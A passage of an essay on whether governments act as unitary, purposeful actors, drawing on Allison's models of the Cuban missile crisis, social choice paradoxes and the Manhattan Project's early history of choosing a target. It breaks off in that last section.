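# Do governments and militaries act for a single reason? Evidence from the atomic bomb to military AI

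## What it means to say that a government has a purpose

People commonly explain what a state does as they would explain what a person does. On the usual account, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor to relieve the pressure that the United States was putting on it in the Far East. On one account, the Soviet Union built missile sites in Cuba in 1962 to probe American intentions. Such explanations treat a government or an army as a unitary actor, a single agent with one set of goals, one view of the facts and one choice to make. But a government is made up of many people in many offices. Political scientists have disputed since the 1960s how much that matters, and whether an analyst who asks only what "Washington" or "Moscow" wanted will explain the past badly or predict the future badly. Anyone who forecasts how armed forces will use artificial intelligence likewise has to decide whether to ask what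 a country wants or what its separate offices do.

### Motive, cause and justification

The question "Why did the United States bomb Hiroshima?" can be understood in different ways. One is as a question about motive, meaning what President Harry Truman and his advisers hoped to achieve. In Voices of the Manhattan Project's *J. Samuel Walker's Interview*, the historian answers in terms of motive, saying that in the summer of 1945 Truman and his advisers wanted to end the war as quickly as possible and the bomb looked like the most promising way to do it.

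The question can also be about what caused the action. According to an essay on the History News Network, when Truman became president in April 1945 he inherited a secret project that had cost nearly $2 billion, along with the assumption that the United States would use the bomb once it had one. Because of that assumption, he and his advisers did not look for ways to avoid using the bomb. The assumption helps to explain the bombing, but acting on it was nobody's purpose.

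Someone who asks why a government acted may also want a justification, meaning a defence of the action, often given afterwards. The familiar defence of the atomic bomb is that it spared American soldiers an invasion of Japan. Whether or not that defence is good, it is weak evidence of motive, because some historians doubt that Truman ever saw the bomb and the invasion as alternatives. He could not know that the bomb would end the war, and the military kept planning a November invasion.

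Philosophers draw nearly the same lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which favour an action in the eyes of a well-informed and impartial observer, from motivating reasons, which the agent takes to favour the action and acts on. It adds explanatory reasons, which explain an action without necessarily justifying it or having moved the agent. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. The supposed infidelity is what motivates him. What explains the killing is the fact that he believes in it, and nothing justifies it, since she is innocent. (An official's public defence of a policy counts as a justification here even when it is a poor one. Philosophers keep "normative reason" for the considerations that really do favour the act.)

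The encyclopedia also gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. It might do so because the tax will reduce child obesity, or because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. The example is meant to separate good reasons from actual ones, but it also raises a question about whose reasons they are. The shares give a reason to some of the government's members, and in that case it is not obvious that the government as such has a reason at all.

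### The parts of a unitary actor

Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, described what analysts assume when they treat a nation as one decision-maker. They assume that the nation has one set of goals, equivalent to a single ranking of outcomes, and that it sees one list of options and has a single estimate of each one's consequences. They also assume that it makes one choice, and that everything its officials do about the problem is part of that choice.

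In decision theory, a rational actor picks the option *a* for which the sum of *p(o | a)* × *u(o)* over all outcomes is largest, where *u(o)* is how much the actor values outcome *o* and *p(o | a)* is how likely that outcome is if the actor takes option *a*. The actor is unitary because there is only one *u*, one *p* and one list of options. If the admirals think a blockade will probably work and the diplomats think it will probably fail, a single *p* cannot represent both opinions.

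Anyone who accepts this picture can infer what a nation wanted from what it did. Penn State World Campus' *The Essence of Decision*, a teaching summary of Allison's 1971 book, gives the rule: a nation that performed some action "must have had ends toward which the action constituted an optimal means." Allison's example comes from the 1960s, when the Soviet Union was spending heavily on defences against ballistic missiles while it seemed to be seeking better relations with the United States. The American president called this a paradox. Allison observed that it is puzzling only to someone who assumes that a single, consistent Soviet Union chose both policies. If one part of the Soviet state was building defences and another was negotiating, there may be no contradiction to explain. Allison therefore set this rational actor model beside two others, one that explains government action as the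 output of organisations following routines and another that explains it as the result of bargaining among officials.

### One agent, rational, with one reason

Discussions of what states want often combine the claims that a government is one agent, that it is rational, and that it acts for one reason. Any of these claims can be false while the other two are true.

A government might be one rational agent and still act for many reasons. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) points out that Allison often wrote as if the analyst's job were to find the single objective behind a decision. Rational choice theory allows an actor to have many goals, as long as it weighs them against one another consistently. The function *u* represents that weighing.

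A government might also be one agent with one aim and fail to be rational. Consider an autocrat who decides everything alone and wants only to stay in power. He may overlook half of his options or misjudge the odds on the rest, as individual people do. (Being misinformed is something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a man who orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol that looks just like one. Philosophers disagree about whether he has a reason to drink it, but even those who say that he has none can grant that he would be acting rationally.)

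The remaining case seems to me the least familiar, so it needs a little more space.

Rational officials who all want the same thing can still fail to act as one. Bendor and Hammond describe a team whose members each see a different part of the situation, and see it imperfectly. Even if they agree on goals, somebody has to decide who tells what to whom. Two patrols guarding the same coast may leave a gap between them because each believes the other is covering it. An observer who infers a purpose from the gap will be wrong, because nobody intended it.

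Rational members do not guarantee a rational whole, either. Suppose that three officials vote on whether to strike, blockade or negotiate:

| Official | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strike | Blockade | Negotiate |
| B | Blockade | Negotiate | Strike |
| C | Negotiate | Strike | Blockade |

Each official has a consistent ranking, but a majority (A and C) prefers striking to blockading, a majority (A and B) prefers blockading to negotiating, and a majority (B and C) prefers negotiating to striking. The group's preferences run in a circle, so no single function *u* can describe them, and the result may depend on which pair of options the officials vote on first.

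Bendor and Hammond sort models of policymaking into twelve kinds, according to whether there is one decision-maker, several with shared goals or several with conflicting goals, whether the decision-makers are perfectly rational, and whether they have complete information. They place Allison's rational actor model in just one of these kinds, in which a single, perfectly rational decision-maker has complete information. Refuting that model does not refute the other three kinds in which the government is a single actor.

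### Several reasons, or one reason and a bonus

According to the History News Network essay, Truman and his advisers expected the bomb to help win the war, save American lives, punish Japan, help impose American terms and justify the money spent. As a "possible bonus", it would also frighten the Soviet Union. Historians have argued over how to rank these aims. According to the Association for Asian Studies' *Historical Inquiry and the Public Memory*, Herbert Feis saw the central aim as military and Gar Alperovitz saw it as diplomatic, while most historians now accept Barton Bernstein's view that intimidating the Soviets was a bonus rather than the primary reason.

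A government may have had several reasons for an action, or one main reason and some welcome side effects. Both descriptions can fit the same list of benefits, but they imply different things about what would have happened if the circumstances had changed. An action is overdetermined when it had several reasons, any of which might have been enough. To illustrate the difference, suppose an action's drawbacks add up to 10, and a government acts whenever the benefits add up to more than that.

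| Case | Military benefit | Diplomatic benefit | Acts without the military benefit? | Acts without the diplomatic benefit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason and a bonus | 12 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Overdetermined | 12 | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Neither enough alone | 6 | 6 | No | No |

If a government would still act without the military benefit, its decision was overdetermined, and the diplomatic benefit was more than a bonus. Taking away the diplomatic benefit instead can't distinguish the two cases, because the government would act in both. Sometimes the military benefit does disappear, because an enemy surrenders or a threat turns out to be imaginary, and the government's next decision is unusually informative about which case applies.

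A bonus can also become decisive. If the cost in the top row rises from 10 to 14, the military benefit of 12 is no longer enough on its own, but it is still enough when combined with the bonus. Bendor and Hammond make a related point in reply to Allison, who thought that defending Cuba might have been a subsidiary effect of the Soviet missile deployment but not its overriding objective. They argue that Soviet leaders would still have been less inclined to send the missiles if doing so had clearly harmed Cuba's defence, so that goal was relevant to the choice.

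All of this assumes that one person is weighing the reasons. In a real government, one adviser's main reason may be only a side benefit to another, and a third may not care about it at all. A list of reasons compiled from several people's papers is then not a list of any one person's reasons, and the question of which was the main one may have no answer.

### The case for the assumption

Despite these objections, scholars still use the unitary actor, mostly because it simplifies analysis. Allison called it a "productive shorthand" that makes unwieldy complexity manageable. Bendor and Hammond say that scholars adopt it to save their effort for the relations between states. The model also requires little information, so an analyst who knows nothing about the quarrels inside a foreign ministry can still ask what a state in a given position would gain from each option. Alden (2017), in *Critiques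 of the rational actor model and foreign policy decision making*, adds that some rationalists think the international setting shapes states' choices more than anything domestic does. On this view, the same reasoning should apply to every state because no state has a government above it.

The theory of nuclear deterrence shows how useful it can be to treat a government as a single actor with a purpose. Allison describes the strategist Thomas Schelling's argument that equal arsenals do not by themselves make nuclear war unlikely. If either side could destroy the other's weapons by striking first, a rational opponent with certain values might choose to strike. If each side could still retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing a first strike, no rational opponent would. Schelling needed only these two calculations about an imagined opponent to reach his conclusion, without surveying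 past cases or knowing how any defence ministry worked.

The economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known general defence of unrealistic assumptions in a 1953 essay. In a passage that Evonomics reprints, he argues that we can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that he knows the mathematics of the table and instantly calculates every angle. The player doesn't do this, but he would not be an expert unless he could reach much the same result some other way. Friedman judged a theory by whether its predictions hold, and considered it largely irrelevant that its assumptions were unrealistic. By the same reasoning, a defender of the unitary actor can accept that government offices squabble, as long as the resulting decisions are close to what one sensible person would have chosen.

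Friedman thought an assumption could work for one purpose and fail for another, though. He expected that treating cigarette makers as perfect competitors would give a broadly correct forecast of how a tax would change the retail price. The same assumption failed for wartime price controls. Perfect competitors would have cut production when their costs rose and their prices were fixed, but the cigarette makers substantially increased it, presumably to protect their brands and market shares. So the useful question is which of a government's actions we can predict correctly by treating it as if it had a purpose.

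We call the billiard player an expert because we have seen him make the shots. We cannot assume that a government is an expert without checking its record, and a government that miscalculates does not go bankrupt as readily as a firm does. In *Friedman and Machlup on the Significance of Testing Economic Assumptions*, Melitz (1965) distinguished between the assumptions that imply a hypothesis and auxiliary assumptions about the setting of the test. He argued that when the auxiliary assumptions are false, every test result carries less weight. This is a serious problem for analysts of foreign policy, who usually have to guess what a government knew and wanted at the time. If they guess wrong, the success or failure of a prediction is weak evidence about whether the government was a single actor.

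### What would count against it

Disagreement among officials is not enough to refute the assumption that a government acts like a single actor with stable goals. Officials disagree in every government, and individuals are often undecided before they act. The assumption is still useful shorthand if the officials end up making the choices that such an actor would have made. Behaviour that contradicts its predictions counts against it. For example, a programme might continue unchanged after its purpose has gone, one agency might undo another's work with no gain to the country, or a government's choice might depend on which office handles the matter even though the stakes are the same.

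Allison compares watching a government to watching a chess game in which only the moves appear on a screen. The observer will naturally assume that a single player is moving each side's pieces to win. Over several games, though, the same pieces might attack by a fixed routine whatever the opponent does. Or a rook might make a move that loses its own side a knight for no comparable gain, but leaves the rook as the chief guard of the palace. Either pattern would give the observer reason to suspect that several players control one side's pieces, even without hearing them argue.

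Two cautions apply to this sort of evidence. An analyst who can invent goals after the event can defend the assumption against any evidence, by crediting the government with whatever purpose fits what it did, however strange. The goals must therefore be established independently of the action they are meant to explain. Erratic behaviour also does not prove that a government is divided. Bendor and Hammond sketch a game in which the United States decides how closely to inspect Cuba and the Soviet Union decides whether to put missiles there. Close inspection deters the missiles, but once there are no missiles it is a waste. Lax inspection then invites them back, which makes close inspection worthwhile again. Because neither side has a settled best move, two unified and rational governments would each do best to act unpredictably.

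Different kinds of evidence can test different parts of the assumption. Archives are the best source on motive because they show what officials wanted and knew, and whether anybody made a decision at all. They cannot show directly what a differently organised government would have done in the same position. A well-documented crisis lets researchers test rival theories against the same events. However, a single crisis may be unusual, and researchers would most expect a government to behave like one actor when a small group is deciding under extreme danger.

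Statistical studies can show whether facts about a government's internal workings improve predictions across many cases, even if the motives in any one case remain unclear. Experimenters can give the same problem to individuals and to groups and compare their choices, but the stakes are small and the settings artificial. Forecasting records come closest to the test Friedman asked for, because forecasters make their predictions before the outcome is known. In the United States government's recent handling of AI, researchers can compare orders from the top with what departments then did, but the archives are still mostly closed, and much of what officials have said in public is justification for their actions.

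## Theories of how organisations produce government action

Graham Allison set out his two alternatives to the rational actor model in a 1969 paper, and at greater length in a 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*. In both he explained the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 three times, using a different model each time. The book became a standard text on how bureaucracies shape foreign policy. Bendor and Hammond counted 84 citations of the paper and the book in 58 journals in 1990 alone, though they thought some of what readers had learned from the models was mistaken. Allison and the historian Philip Zelikow published a rewritten version of the book in 1999, which kept all three models but revised each of them, partly in response to critics.

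### What a single actor would do

Under the rational actor model, a government becomes less likely to choose an option as its drawbacks grow or its chance of success falls. Allison inferred from this rule that the ability to retaliate against a nuclear first strike deters such a strike but also makes limited wars more likely, because each side can expect the other not to answer a small war with a suicidal nuclear one.

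Inferring goals from actions is riskier. In 1969 the American defense secretary, Melvin Laird, inferred from 200 large Soviet missiles that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to strike first. His inference works only if someone in Moscow chose the number of missiles to suit a strategy. A ministry that renewed the previous year's order every year could also have ended up with 200.

Allison noticed that analysts have ways of keeping the model when it doesn't fit the facts. They may credit the nation with a trait, such as Soviet "defense-mindedness", or admit that a government had factions but explain its policy by the aims of the faction that won. When the Soviet Union did not build the missile lead that Americans had predicted, some analysts called this a Soviet mistake. Any of these explanations could be right in a particular case, but they protect the model from contrary evidence, just as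 goals invented after the event do.

### Actions as the output of routines

Allison's next model explains what a government does as the output of organisations following their routines. He first called it "organizational process", but he and Zelikow renamed it the organisational behaviour model, as Bernstein notes in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

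The idea goes back to Herbert Simon, who argued that people cannot examine every option or foresee every consequence, because their attention and knowledge are limited. They tend to stop searching once they find an option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. Suppose officials consider plans one at a time and accept the first that scores at least 65 out of 100. If three plans would score 55, 70 and 90, in that order, the officials take the second and never look at the third. An observer who assumed that they had compared all three would have to imagine some goal that the second plan served better than the third.

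Habit largely determines which plan an organisation considers first. Allison describes officials looking for solutions near the symptom of a problem, and then near what they are already doing. He drew on Richard Cyert and James March's work on business firms. In their account, a firm seldom resolves the conflicts between its goals. Different departments handle successive problems according to their own priorities, and the firm tolerates the resulting inconsistency.

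Allison pictured a government as a loose alliance of such organisations, with leaders on top. Nobody could handle all of foreign policy alone, so each organisation gets a share of the work and a good deal of freedom in doing it. Standard operating procedures, the routines that an organisation fixes in advance for each type of task, allow hundreds of people to act together. Allison compared them to the plays of an American football team. The quarterback calls a play that all eleven players have practised, because the team would fail if each player did what he thought best or waited for the quarterback's instructions.

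Leaders therefore choose among the actions that their organisations already know how to perform. Chinese leaders could decide to enter the Korean War only because they had an army that was trained, equipped and able to get there. Once they had decided, the action itself consisted of platoons south of the Yalu river advancing and firing according to the army's routines. Leaders also depend on organisations to tell them that a problem exists, and their reports may already favour certain answers.

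An organisation's working goals are often little more than avoiding certain troubles and maintaining its staff and budget. Since it cannot estimate the odds of everything that might happen, it prepares for a few standard scenarios. The US Air Force's Tactical Air Command, for example, designed its planes and trained its pilots to fight enemy aircraft. It was more likely to have to support ground troops in limited wars such as Vietnam, but it prepared little for this.

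For an analyst of this kind, the best guess about an organisation's behaviour next year is its behaviour this year, slightly altered. Franklin Roosevelt complained that changing the Navy was like punching a feather bed, because he could go on until he was exhausted and the bed would be just as it was before. The analyst also expects a gap between what leaders decide and what their organisations carry out, and clumsy results when an organisation applies an old routine to a new problem. Large changes usually follow a disaster or several years of tight budgets, while a generous budget tends to buy more of what the organisation already wanted.

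### Actions as the result of bargaining

The governmental politics model is about individual officials, whom Allison calls players. The teaching summary *The Essence of Decision (Allison 1971)* describes each player as pursuing a mixture of national, organisational, group and personal interests. Players' power comes from formal authority, expertise, control of money or information, and access to other powerful people. They meet in "action channels", regular routes to a decision such as the federal budget process, which settle in advance who will take part.

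Allison calls the outcome a resultant, a term from mechanics. If two people push a cart in different directions, it may roll in a third direction that neither wanted. Similarly, a policy may result from compromise and confusion among officials, none of whom would have chosen it.

In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official who worked on these ideas with Allison, argued that most officials sincerely want to protect the country but come to see the health of their own organisation as vital to national security. They care about the organisation's budget, independence and morale, and about what Halperin called its essence, the dominant group's view of what it is for. Air force officers who think their service exists to fly combat aircraft may have little enthusiasm for missiles, even if missiles would bring in more money.

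One of Halperin's main examples was the American decision of 1967 to build a defence against ballistic missiles. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, opposed it. The military chiefs and influential members of Congress wanted a large system to protect against the Soviet Union. McNamara then announced a small system directed at China, in a speech he spent largely arguing against the large one. The decision is hard to explain by a single strategy. In Halperin's account, it makes more sense as President Lyndon Johnson's way of giving each side something.

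The best-known prediction from this model is that "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that an official's views follow from his job. Allison thought the leanings that come with a job were enough to predict officials' positions reliably, though he added that people also bring their own "baggage" to it. Another prediction is that a policy may change because different people attended the meeting, even if the country's interests and its organisations' routines have not changed.

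The three models differ most clearly in what they predict when circumstances change. The table below is simplified, and each column is written as if only one model applied.

| What changes | Rational actor | Organisational behaviour | Governmental politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat behind a programme disappears | The government stops, unless the programme serves another goal | The programme goes on with small changes | The programme goes on if its supporters can still outbargain its opponents |
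| A leader orders something new | Officials do it | Officials do the nearest thing they have a routine for | Officials who would lose by it delay, or appeal to allies |
| Another department takes over the problem | Nothing | The new department applies its own routines | Different officials bargain, with different stakes |

The last two columns are hard to tell apart in practice. Bendor and Hammond point out that Allison mentions conflicting goals and empire-building when he describes organisational routines, and misunderstandings and limited attention when he describes bargaining. Allison and Halperin merged the two models in 1972. Bendor and Hammond thought this was a step in the wrong direction, because combining theories before saying exactly what each assumes makes it easy to contradict oneself.

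### Whether the single actor got a fair test

Bendor and Hammond suspected that Allison had set up the rational actor model partly in order to knock it down. His rational actor faces one decision at one moment and knows what each option will lead to. A more realistic one would weigh effects that last for years, such as a president's reputation for firmness. It would also be unsure of the other side's motives, and would need some attitude to risk. (Bendor and Hammond grant that game theorists mostly learned how to handle uncertainty about an opponent's preferences after Allison had written his book.)

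A more basic problem is that Allison's formal model has no opponent in it. In the game of chicken, two countries each decide whether to concede or to press on. Bendor and Hammond give these payoffs, with the first country's listed first:

| | Second country concedes | Second country presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **First country concedes** | 0, 0 | −3, 8 |
| **First country presses on** | 8, −3 | −10, −10 |

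Each country would most like to press on while the other concedes. If each expects the other to concede, both press on and get their worst result. Two unified and rational governments could therefore produce an outcome that neither wanted, and a historian might mistake it for the work of muddled bureaucracies.

In defending the rational actor model, Bendor and Hammond accept that any of the four outcomes could plausibly occur in a game of chicken, so knowing that both sides are rational is not enough to predict the outcome. They show that Allison's comparison was unfair to the model, but not that it would do better than his other models in a fair one. Allison and Zelikow seem to have accepted at least part of the criticism, because their revised version of the model draws on game theory and psychology.

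### What routines can do

Allison wrote as if organisations that follow simple rules must behave in simple and predictable ways. Bendor and Hammond gave several counterexamples. In one of them each decision depends only on the last, according to the rule

*x*(next) = 3.7 × *x* × (1 − *x*).

Starting from 0.4, the next five values are 0.888, 0.368, 0.861, 0.444 and 0.913, and the sequence never settles down. Most people who saw only the numbers would think they were random, although the rule involves no chance.

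Presumably no ministry follows that formula, which Bendor and Hammond offered only as a point of logic. Another of their examples is closer to office life. An official has two methods, which succeed with probability *p* and a lower probability *q*. He becomes more inclined to use a method each time it works and less inclined each time it fails. Someone who knew the odds would always use the better method, but in the long run this official uses it only a fraction (1 − *q*) / [(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)] of the time. If the success rates are 80% and 60%, he uses the better method two-thirds of the time and never settles on it.

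Sometimes the complexity of an organisation's behaviour comes from outside it. A disaster relief agency may follow its plan exactly, but nobody can predict where it will be next month without knowing where the floods will be. An organisation may also have so many rules that outsiders cannot tell which it will apply. A lawyer who knows every precedent, for example, may still be unable to predict which one a judge will follow. Intricate behaviour is therefore weak evidence that somebody planned it, and an analyst who knows an organisation's routines still needs to know what will trigger them.

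Bendor and Hammond also objected to the idea that organisations must be at least as limited as the people in them. Members can work on different parts of a problem at once and become expert in their own. An organisation can also be more reliable than any of its teams. The US Navy's project office for the Polaris missile had several teams work independently on a key component. If each of *n* teams has a chance *p* of finishing on time, the chance that at least one will finish is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With four teams that each have a 50% chance, this is about 94%.

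Simon thought that routines free people to attend to whatever is new in a situation, a more favourable view than readers of Allison might expect. Bendor and Hammond explain the difference by the standard of comparison. Simon compared organisations favourably with individuals of limited ability, whereas Allison seemed to find them lacking next to a perfectly rational person. But a president without routines to rely on could hardly gather intelligence or run a blockade.

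Allison and Zelikow concede most of this in their revised account, where they describe organisations as first enlarging and then constraining what people can do. The prediction of small, gradual changes can still hold as a tendency. Allison claimed no more than that in 1969, when he warned that his statements about organisations held only "more or less".

### Presidents and their subordinates

Other critics thought that Allison had made leaders look too weak. The political scientist Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, disputed the idea that an American president is trapped by his own government. A president appoints the heads of the departments, decides who gets to speak to him, influences departmental budgets, and can dismiss department heads who keep disagreeing with him. They therefore do not bargain with him as independent players. In Krasner's view, departments make policy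 on their own only when the president is not paying attention, and what he pays attention to depends on what he values. Krasner added that routines cannot explain abrupt changes such as President Richard Nixon's visit to China.

Krasner also doubted that officials' views follow from the offices they hold. The defense secretary argued for diplomacy in discussions of Vietnam in 1966 and 1967, while the secretary of state defended the prerogatives of the military. Some of John Kennedy's advisers in October 1962 had no department to defend. Krasner thought that culture and personal values explained their positions better than their offices did.

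Krasner worried more about responsibility. Voters can sensibly punish a leader for a bad policy only if the leader could have acted differently. If a bureaucratic "machine" produced the Vietnam War, nobody in particular is to blame, and a new president would be constrained by the same machine. Krasner observed that leaders may find this explanation convenient, since they would rather seem ineffectual than wicked.

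Krasner himself supplied some of the reasonable replies to his argument. He conceded that Allison was more convincing about how organisations carry out decisions than about how leaders reach them. He also allowed that, when time is short, a president may have to accept the options his officials give him. Another reply is that a president's attention is limited, whatever his values. If he follows ten questions closely, his departments will handle thousands of others and still write most of the briefing papers on the ten.

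I think the worry about responsibility rests on treating an explanation as an excuse. A leader who knows he cannot fully control a military operation has a reason not to begin a dangerous one, and voters can blame him if he ignores that reason. Krasner came close to saying this when he compared a nation in a crisis to a drunk staggering on a cliff, who should keep well away from the edge.

Bendor and Hammond asked why a president would ever need to bargain with people he can dismiss. He might need to because his subordinates have allies elsewhere, especially in Congress, who can cause him trouble, or because they know things he doesn't. Both advantages are limited. If the outside allies are divided, the president can choose which of them to side with. Officials who rely on his ignorance will not want to negotiate, because that might alert him to it. Officials also often want the same thing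 but disagree about what will work, in which case they may try to persuade each other with evidence instead of bargaining.

Allison wrote oddly little about hierarchy, even though an organisation's structure helps to determine which disputes reach the top. Bendor and Hammond cite Warner Schilling's discussion of a plan to reorganise the American army, navy and air force into separate commands for all-out war, limited war and the defence of the continent. The air force and the navy were arguing over whether to launch nuclear weapons from land or from sea. Under the plan, that argument would take place inside the all-out war command, while the air force's internal argument about how much to spend on tactical aircraft would become a dispute between two commands. Different superiors would then settle these disputes, and might reach different decisions.

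Given these criticisms, it makes more sense to ask which model fits a particular issue than which is true of governments in general. A leader who cares about an issue, follows it closely and can enforce his decisions may give the government a single purpose on it. If any of those conditions is missing, routines and bargaining have more influence over what the government does.

### One decision and three reasons

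Theorists have also considered groups without a bureaucracy, in which a few equal and reasonable people vote. Even they can act together without sharing a reason. Suppose three ministers are deciding whether to build a radar station on an ally's coast. (This case and the others below are invented.) Each minister is asked whether a given benefit is a good enough reason to build.

| Minister | Warning of an attack | Pleasing the ally | Saving jobs at a factory | Build the station? |
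|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Result** | Loses 1–2 | Loses 1–2 | Loses 1–2 | Wins 3–0 |

The ministers agree unanimously to build the station, although most of them reject any given reason for building it. Each minister can give a good reason for their own vote, but the government has no reason of that kind for building the station, unless we count the vote itself.

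The decision is also hard to reverse. If the danger of an attack goes away, A will change sides, but the ministers will still vote 2–1 for the station. The vote will also be 2–1 if only the ally loses interest, or if only the factory finds other work. The ministers will reject the station only if two of the three reasons disappear. The group's decision is overdetermined, so someone who treated the government as a single person would expect it to have more than one sufficient reason, but each minister has only one.

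### Votes that go round in circles

The Marquis de Condorcet described circular majorities in the eighteenth century. The three officials in the earlier example had one, with majorities preferring striking to blockading, blockading to negotiating, and negotiating to striking. Suppose their chairman has them vote on two of the options, and then on the winner against the third.

| First vote | Winner | Final vote | Decision |
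|---|---|---|---|
| Strike or blockade | Strike | Strike or negotiate | Negotiate |
| Blockade or negotiate | Blockade | Blockade or strike | Strike |
| Negotiate or strike | Negotiate | Negotiate or blockade | Blockade |

The chairman can get any of the three decisions by choosing the order of the votes. An outsider who saw only the decision would probably attribute it to what the government wanted, although each official's preferences are the same in every row.

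A hierarchy can influence a decision as a chairman does, by setting the order in which options are compared, even if nobody planned it that way. For example, one department may compare two options and send the one it prefers to a superior, who compares it with a third. Hammond developed this idea in his own work on bureaucratic structure.

Better voting rules would not remove the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the whole group. He asked that a rule should:

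- work whatever rankings the members happen to have, and always give the group a consistent ranking;
- put one option above another if every member does;
- rank any two options by looking only at how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which the group's ranking is always the ranking of one particular member.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that a group will avoid cycles, but many groups never run into one. Majority voting among an odd number of officials will not produce a cycle if they all place their options on the same scale, say from most to least forceful, and each likes an option less the further it lies from his favourite. In the example, the cycle arises because the official who most wants to negotiate ranks the blockade, the middle option, last. If he ranked striking last instead, the blockade would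 beat either alternative by 2–1. Krasner remarks that presidents appoint people who share their values, and such people are more likely to see their options on a common scale.

### Consistent members and an inconsistent group

A group can contradict itself about facts as well as preferences. Suppose a board of three has to decide whether to deploy an automated air defence system. All three members agree that they should deploy it if, and only if, it is reliable and urgently needed.

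| Member | Is it reliable? | Is the need urgent? | Deploy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each member's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Someone who read only the minutes of the first two votes would confidently predict that the board would deploy the system.

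Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty is general. Suppose a procedure accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, counts all members equally, and settles every question in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that question. No such procedure can ensure that the group's judgments on a set of connected questions like these are both complete and consistent.

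*Group Agency* (List and Pettit, 2011) argues that a group can have beliefs and purposes, and that it can be consistent if it stops settling each question separately. If the board voted on reliability and need and then accepted whatever follows, it would deploy the system, although only A is in favour. If it voted only on deployment, it would reject the system without having a joint view of why. If it let B judge reliability and C judge need, it would deploy the system even though both of them oppose deployment.

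Alternatively, the members can check each new vote against their earlier decisions. If they find a contradiction, they can change the new decision or revise an old one. List and Pettit argue that a group that does this reliably can be an agent in its own right, with judgments that differ from those of most of its members.

This is a good argument that a group can act like a single person, but it does not show that the group's reasons are its members' motives. If the board deploys the system after voting on the two premises, it can explain its decision by saying that the system is reliable and the need is urgent, even though only A believes both.

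Consistency also takes work, because somebody has to notice the contradictions. A secretary who keeps good minutes may be enough for a board of three, but in a government the navy may never see the foreign ministry's minutes. Cabinet committees, budget offices and national security staffs exist partly to compare what departments are doing, and they can check only some of it. Theory alone therefore gives no reason to expect a government to be a single actor unless people have made it one, but it doesn't prove that they can't. They may also succeed on one question and fail on another, even when the same government is deciding both on the same day.

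## Why the Manhattan Project continued after its first purpose was gone

The Manhattan Project was the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs. American research began in 1939, the Army took over in 1942, and the bombs were ready in the summer of 1945. The scientists who first called for the work feared that Germany would get the bomb before anyone else. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that it would not, but the Americans carried on at full speed. Since the project had lost one of its benefits, what the Americans did next may show which other reasons they had, or whether they needed another reason.

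### Insurance against a German bomb

In the summer of 1939 Albert Einstein, prompted by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, warned President Franklin Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible. According to Alexander Sachs, who discussed the warning with him, Roosevelt saw the aim as stopping the Nazis from blowing up the United States. He set up a committee, which achieved little. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how the committee's head filed away a British report on the bomb without showing it to his scientists. A physicist from the British programme had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three.

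The Americans entered this race without knowing whether anyone else was in it. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, told the president that there might be a race, but that he had no indication of the enemy's progress and had taken "no definite steps toward finding out" (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*). Roosevelt replied that the work should be pushed because time was "very much of the essence" (*Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*, 1942). That summer the physicist Arthur Compton warned that German atomic bombs might fall on the United States in 1943. He had no intelligence to support this and assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew. At about the same time, German officials were concluding that a bomb would take too long to be useful in the war.

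Even in 1942, insurance against an enemy bomb was not the only purpose. In a report to Roosevelt that March, Bush wrote that the successful use of atomic bombs "might be determining in the war effort", and only then that it would be very serious if the enemy got them first. Arjun Makhijani quotes the report in a 1995 *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article on the choice of target.

### How Japan became the target

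On 5 May 1943, the Military Policy Committee, which supervised the project, discussed where to use the first bomb. Those present included the science administrators Bush and James Conant, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project for the Army. The committee's *Minutes of Meetings* record a general view that the best target would be a concentration of Japanese ships at Truk, a harbour in the Pacific. If the bomb failed to go off there, it would sink in water too deep for easy salvage. The members preferred a Japanese target because they thought the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from a bomb they recovered.

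The Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), which Makhijani heads, describes this as a decision that ruled out Germany as a target. In his 1995 article, Makhijani called the discussion a "blue-sky exercise", which seems more accurate. Groves listed it under "Decisions" in the minutes but recorded only a general view, and the committee was discussing a weapon at least a year away. The members were wary of dropping a dud on Germany because they believed German scientists were working on a bomb, so the discussion does not show that fear of Germany had faded.

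Later in 1943 the head of the project's ordnance group chose the B-29 to carry the bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission's official historians inferred that Japan was already the target, since the United States never intended to use the B-29 in Europe. The inference is reasonable, because no other suitable bomber had the range for the Pacific. But the British Lancaster could also have carried an atomic bomb, and when Groves raised it as a back-up in March 1944, the commander of the Army Air Forces insisted on an American-made aeroplane, a preference an air force might have whatever the target was.

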